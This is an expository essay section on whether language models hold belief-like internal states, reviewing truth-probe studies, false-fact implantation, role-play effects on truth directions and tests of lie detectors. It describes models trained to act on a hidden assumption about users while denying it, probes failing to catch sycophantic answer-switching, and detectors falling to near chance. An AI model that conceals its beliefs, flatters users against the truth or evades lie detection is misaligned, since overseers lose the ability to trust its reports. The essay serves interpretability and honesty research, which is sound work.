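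## Evidence from inside the model: is there a common state behind the behaviour?

Suppose a model books a train to Madrid for someone who wants to visit the Spanish parliament, answers "Madrid" when a quiz asks for Spain's capital, and refuses a bet that the capital is Barcelona. It may use one stored fact each time, or it may have three separate mechanisms that happen to agree. To find out, researchers can look for a state in the model's activity that marks "Madrid is the capital of Spain" as true and check whether all three responses depend on it.

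### How researchers train a truth probe

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell collected 6,084 statements on six subjects, about half of them true, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat". They ran each statement through a language model and recorded the activity at the last token in a chosen layer. They used the last token because information in these models only flows forwards, so the activity at an opening "The" can't reflect the rest of the sentence. They then trained a small neural network to turn the activity into a number between 0 and 1, high for true statements and low for false ones. Probes trained on five of the subjects did well on the sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment with a larger model, and their probes classified between 69% and 97% of statements correctly, depending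 on the subject and the layer. (The same two philosophers later proposed the four standards for a belief-like state.)

Collin Burns and colleagues had published a method in 2022 that needs no labels. It uses pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". If the probe gives the two statements the numbers *p*₊ and *p*₋, its penalty is

(1 − *p*₊ − *p*₋)² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)².

The first term penalizes pairs of numbers that don't add up to 1. The second stops the probe from satisfying the first by answering 0.5 every time. A pair of 0.6 and 0.4 has a penalty of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 has a penalty of 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe towards extreme answers however unsure the model is, so, as Levinstein and Herrmann point out, its outputs can't be the model's degrees of belief. The probes trained by Burns and colleagues often classified over 80% of statements correctly.

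Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then presented evidence that a single direction can be enough to separate true statements from false ones. If we treat the list of numbers at a token as a point in space, true statements lie further along this direction than false ones. A probe that only measures position along a line is very simple, so its success is better evidence than a more complex probe's would be that the model has already separated truths from falsehoods. Their truth directions also worked on new topics and sentence structures.

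### The trouble with "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested their probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes that had classified 81–83% of scientific statements correctly did so for only 37–41% of the negated ones, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to 53–60%. Probes trained by Burns's method scored 50–57%, usually because they had learned to recognise which statements contained a negation.

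A probe that gets 37% of two-way choices right would get 63% right if its answers were all reversed, so it must be picking up something systematic. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, looked for the cause by training a separate probe at every layer of a small Llama model. They trained the probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10, the probes ranked the negated sentences almost perfectly backwards. By the middle layers, they worked on both kinds. One explanation is that the early layers register whether a city and a country belong together, and later layers process the "not". This can't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because they probed late layers of a different model. But the study shows that a probe can fail because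 researchers read the wrong layer, even though the model represents truth in another.

More training data wouldn't stop a probe from tracking common opinion instead of truth, since the two largely coincide on statements researchers can label. Levinstein and Herrmann add that checking for coherence doesn't help much. The probability that a statement is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, is always 1. A probe for "true and commonly believed" could therefore satisfy Burns's first term perfectly.

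A probe with only two possible outputs must classify every statement as true or false, including statements the model has no information about. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) instead uses a probe that sorts statements into more than two classes.

### Carrying over to new kinds of truth

If a model uses one state to mark truths of every sort, a probe trained on one sort should work on the others. Poulis and colleagues found that some probes did. One trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" ranked true statements about cities above false ones 96% of the time, and almost 100% of the time when the prompt first asked whether the statement was correct. True sums and true statements about cities have very little in common apart from being true, so a shared state is a natural explanation.

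The probes did much worse when the model had to keep track of intermediate results. One task was to judge whether exactly two of Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing and Dortmund are in Germany. A probe trained on a two-city version of this task ranked true statements above false ones only 57% of the time. A probe trained on the five-city version did so 82% of the time, so the model's activity contained the information, but in a different form from the two-city task. Probes trained on one-step sums also did poorly on sums with two or three steps. The models were small, with two to nine billion weights, and may have had trouble with the tasks themselves.

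*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of truths on a larger Llama model: truths of definition, logic, ethics and ordinary fact, and truths about fiction, such as Frodo carrying the One Ring to Mordor. Probes trained on any one of these five types worked well on the others. This supports the idea of a single marker of truth, but makes it harder to call that marker belief. Someone who says that Frodo carried the Ring believes only that he does so in the story, and a probe that gives the same reading for this claim and for a fact about boiling water doesn't show the difference.

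The same probes almost completely failed on flattery. The researchers asked a model a science question, then asked it again on behalf of a user who claimed a doctorate and preferred another answer. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth could hardly distinguish cases where the model switched to the user's answer from cases where it kept its own. Their ranking score was about 0.55, where guessing gives 0.5. But a probe trained on all the data sets together, including flattery, did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have truth directions of varying generality, from ones that work everywhere to ones that work for a single kind of statement.

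Posttraining may be partly responsible for the failure. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on flattery in versions of the model that had only been pretrained, compared with 0.62 after posttraining. So posttraining seems to have weakened the connection between some belief-like properties, even though it was a candidate for what holds them together.

### A state that can be read but isn't used

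Ying and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these directions. They pushed the activity of a small Llama model along a direction as it answered 1,024 factual questions, and measured the change in the odds of the right answer relative to a wrong one. Pushing along directions specific to one kind of statement multiplied these odds by about 1.05 on average, while pushing along the most general direction multiplied them by about 0.93, so the model did slightly worse.

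So the general direction is easy to read, but the model may not rely on it. Ying and colleagues suggest that the probe may be adding together several specific directions, and that only these specific directions affect the output. A probe can read such a sum even if the model never uses it. But the test was somewhat unfair to the general direction, because that direction partly reflected flattery and the questions were all about facts. The effects were also small, and none of the directions reliably turned a wrong answer into a right one.

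Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the difference between what a probe can read from a model and what the model uses with a man who forecasts share prices very well by reversing the advice of his uncle, who is always wrong. The man's forecasts depend entirely on his uncle's advice, but they aren't his uncle's beliefs, because the uncle buys shares according to his own predictions. A probe can be accurate in the same way, because it is trained to match the labels, whether or not the model relies on the information the probe extracts.

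### Implanting a fact

It is hard to know what a model learned about an ordinary fact, such as the capital of Spain, and where it learned it. Researchers have more control if they give a model a new "fact" and see how the model uses it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false claims, mostly using Llama 3.3 70B. Some claims concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS in January 2025. Others contradicted the training data but were easy to imagine, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour. The claims also included subtle technical errors (Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane) and blatant ones (gravity follows an inverse cube law).

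For each claim, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world where it was true, with supporting details and consequences. They then used three methods to implant the claim. The first was to put a persuasive text, chosen as the best of 20, in the model's prompt. The second was AlphaEdit, a technique that changes selected weights so that the model completes a phrase differently, for example ending "The optimal temperature for cake baking is" with 450°F instead of 350°F. The third was to generate about 40,000 documents written as if the claim were true, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and train the model on them and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

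To test generality, the researchers gave the model tasks where the claim mattered but wasn't mentioned. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should use that temperature when it writes code for a smart oven, and take it into account when it describes safety rules for a commercial bakery or estimates the bakery's oven maintenance costs.

To test robustness, they told the model that someone had trained it on something false and asked for its real opinion, had it look for errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had a second model argue against it for four turns. They also gave a reasoning model more time to think, up to about 1,200 tokens, but this made almost no difference. In one case the model's reasoning mentioned that 350°F was the usual advice, but its answer was still 450°F.

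The internal test checked whether an ordinary truth probe, trained on general knowledge, would classify the new claim as true and the old fact as false based on the model's activity. A stricter version put 20 false and 20 true claims into a smaller model and searched for any direction that separated the false ones from everything true.

| Method | Does the claim guide other tasks? | Does it survive challenge? | Does it look like real knowledge inside? |
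|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive prompt | Yes, for most claims | Often not | Yes to an ordinary probe, no to the stricter one |
| AlphaEdit | Rarely | Rarely | Mostly not |
| Training on documents | Yes, except for some blatant errors | Yes, except for some blatant errors | Yes to an ordinary probe for most claims, and to the stricter one only for the most plausible |

When the model learned a plausible claim from documents, all three properties appeared together, and they all weakened when the claim was absurd. We would expect this pattern if the properties belong to a kind. The inverse cube law is a borderline case. A model trained on it used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

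The model used the prompted claims in its work, and its internal activity marked them as true, but it gave them up under pressure. People treat suppositions similarly, reasoning from them for the sake of argument and then dropping them. An ordinary truth probe couldn't distinguish the prompted claims from those the model had learned thoroughly, so a "true" reading from such a probe is weak evidence of belief.

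The documents may have spelled out many of the consequences used in the generality tests, which would weaken that evidence. Slocum and colleagues found that the variety of the documents was a key reason why claims spread to new tasks, and that variety could have taught the model many separate habits. But some of the consequences were remote. A model that had learned the false law of gravity changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars, which is hard to explain as a separate habit learned for that topic. The stricter probe is also difficult to interpret. It relied partly on a feature for how "normal" a text is, and the artificial documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. So the probe may have detected an odd writing style even though the model did not doubt the claim.

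### Does an edit change what follows from it?

AlphaEdit belongs to a family of techniques that try to find where a model stores a fact and change it there. Chalmers describes how researchers did this for the Eiffel Tower's location. They scrambled the activity for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer produced "Paris", then restored the original activity one piece at a time. Restoring certain activity in a middle layer did the most to bring "Paris" back, apart from restoring the activity just before the output, so they changed that middle layer to make the model produce "Rome".

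The edit carried over to travel advice but not to sentences that began with Rome. Edits can also depend on particular words. Chalmers notes that models handled "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately, so an edit that changes a model's output for one word may not change it for the other.

To help AlphaEdit, Slocum and colleagues turned every clause of their long descriptions, including the consequences, into a separate edit. It still tended to implant one aspect of a claim without the rest. These results suggest that the edits altered a route from a phrase to an answer, much like the imaginary network that stores "Is the capital Paris or Lyon?" separately from the capital itself. They don't show that the original fact was stored piecemeal, because a model could have a unified state that the technique only partly damages. The success of training on documents shows that the same model can connect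 a new claim with much of what it already knows.

### The assistant's view and the character's

A novelist can write a character who says the Moon landing was staged without believing it herself. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model similarly separates its own view from a character's. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, they followed a truth direction through long conversations with Gemma 3 27B. They first told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it examples of reversed answers. The direction reversed as well, so false answers now scored as true. They suspected that the direction tracked whatever answer the situation called for, so they trained a new probe on examples from both normal and opposite days.

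The new probe's readings also reversed in some conversations. The researchers replayed one discussion in which a model comes to claim that it is conscious, and another in which it praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Statements about basic facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, kept their places along the probe's direction, but statements about the topic of the conversation switched between the true and false sides. The model's accuracy on questions about chakras also fell from 78% to zero, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%.

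When the script had two models argue about whether they were conscious, the direction swung back and forth as the model took each side in turn. A science fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun hardly moved it. Lampinen and colleagues therefore think the direction reflects the role the model is playing. The narrow scope of the shift would fit a change of mind, but a sincere person's opinions don't swing back and forth during an argument. The shift was also larger in bigger models than in small ones, so we can't assume that the problem will disappear as models improve.

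von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, asked whether any probe can see past the role. They had three models answer questions as 15 characters with false opinions, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. They define a model's "default belief" as what it consistently says as a helpful assistant with no reason to lie, and they kept only questions where this was true. A good probe should then mark the flat-earther's answers as false.

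Many of the eight existing probes the researchers tested couldn't do this, especially when the true answer and the character's answer followed the same prompt, so the prompt gave no clue. To find out what the probes were tracking, the researchers separated truth from three things that usually accompany it.

- **Probability.** Examples in the prompt rewarded wrong answers, so the model was more likely to give a false answer than a true one.
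- **A character's opinion.** The prompt said, for instance, that a woman called Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to say so.
- **Obedience.** The prompt asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to compare "(13)", which is correct, with "[11]", which follows the instruction.

All eight probes failed at least one of these tests. The researchers then trained a simple probe on elementary facts, including answers that conflicted with an instruction. It passed all three tests and also did best on the characters. So the model's activity contains something that tracks the assistant's answer while the model writes as someone else. But the assistant is also a character that posttraining taught the model to play, so the probe may separate one character's view from the others' without showing that any of them is the model's own. That may be enough for users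 of the assistant, because they want to know the assistant's view. Researchers would still need an intervention to show that the model uses this state, for example when it stops playing the flat-earther and plans a real flight.

### Models that deny what they act on

In role play, the prompt specifies what the model should say. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, instead trained 13 models to act on something they would deny. One kind of model treated every user as a woman. When a user asked it to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it chose the feminine "allée", reasoning that the user was female. When a user asked directly whether it had a view about their gender, it reasoned that it knew and should deny it, then wrote that it had no information. On tasks unlike those in its training, one version assumed the gender it had been trained to assume in 60%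 of cases, and a more recent version did so in 78%.

The researchers then tried several lie detectors. Two read the model's activity, and a third used the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" as answers to 50 unrelated questions. On models that had simply been told to lie, the detectors' median accuracy was 81–85%, weighting lies and honest answers equally. On the specially trained models it fell to 50–65%, where guessing gives 50%. Another AI model that read the written reasoning scored 82%, but the researchers had selected cases where the reasoning revealed the belief, which made the task easier.

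Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. They also point out that to test a lie detector, researchers need a model that definitely believes the opposite of what it says. Researchers can't establish that without some other way of detecting the model's belief, so they can test detectors only on lies they can already detect by other means.

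The detectors' failure doesn't count much against belief-like states, because they tested for signs of dishonesty, not for a state that represents the user as a woman. The translations are some of the better evidence for such a state, because the user's gender affected them even though the task didn't mention it and the model concealed it in its direct answer.

### What a thought log would need

Chalmers's thought log would list what a system judges, wants and supposes from moment to moment. Probes fall well short of this. A probe detects only what researchers trained it to detect, so it can't reveal an attitude nobody thought to look for. Training a probe also requires examples with known answers, which researchers can easily get for Othello boards but not for most other subjects. And researchers are much better at probing for what a system takes to be true than for its goals, since they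 have no independent list of a model's goals to train on.

Sparse autoencoders, networks that describe a model's activity using a few active features at a time, are better at finding things researchers didn't expect. One study of Claude 3 Sonnet used 34 million features, of which about 100 were active at once. When the researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept talking about the bridge. But a list of active concepts doesn't show how they combine into thoughts. If "Greg", "Anna", "Italy" and "France" are all active, the log still has to record who lives where. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues that begins to address this with one probe for names, another for countries and a third for which name goes with which country.

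A model's written reasoning is already in sentences, but Chalmers warns that it often gives an inaccurate account of why the model gave an answer and leaves out much of what led to it. He also thinks a full log would need a theory of what makes a state represent one thing rather than another, and that this theory would probably draw on both the information the state carries and how the system uses it.

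The newer experiments add two requirements for a log of the model's judgements. An entry such as "judges that the Earth is flat" would have to specify whether the view belongs to the assistant, the character or someone the text describes. We would also have to keep rechecking what each direction in the model's activity means, because a direction that means "true" at the start of a conversation may mean something else by the end. Lampinen and colleagues found that pushing the activity along the same direction could have opposite effects on the model's answers at different points in a conversation.

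### How the six tests stand

None of the six tests for an explanatory kind has a clear pass in large models.

| Test | Result so far | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Do the properties occur together? | Partly met | Plausible claims learned from documents guided other tasks, survived challenge and looked like knowledge inside. None of these studies ran the test on ordinary facts that are equally common in the training text. |
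| Do findings carry over to new tasks? | Partly met | Probes carried over from sums to cities and between five kinds of truth, but not to counting or flattery. |
| Does one mechanism explain the properties? | Not yet run | Truth becomes readable in earlier layers for simple facts than for sums, but nobody in these studies traced the process behind either. |
| Does changing the state change behaviour as predicted? | Met for Othello, partly met elsewhere | Specific truth directions had small effects in the right direction. The most general one had the wrong effect, and edits to single facts didn't spread. |
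| Does belief come apart from supposition, pretence and reports of others' views? | Partly met for pretence, not yet run for supposition | One probe tracked the assistant's view through role play. Most didn't, and prompted claims looked true to an ordinary probe. |
| Do simpler descriptions predict less well? | Partly met | Probability, obedience or a character's opinion misled every earlier probe, but one newer probe passed all three checks. |

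The most useful missing experiment would combine this work with the behavioural study by Smolin and Wilder, who found that one hidden number predicted a strong model's stated probabilities, decisions and bets. Researchers could look for an internal state that carries this number and change it, for example from 0.25 to 0.5 for a patient who may have kidney disease. If one state lies behind all the responses, the model's stated probability should rise to about 0.5, and the model should order tests it would have skipped and accept bets it would have refused. If only the stated probability changes, the model has at least two states, even though its behaviour suggested one.
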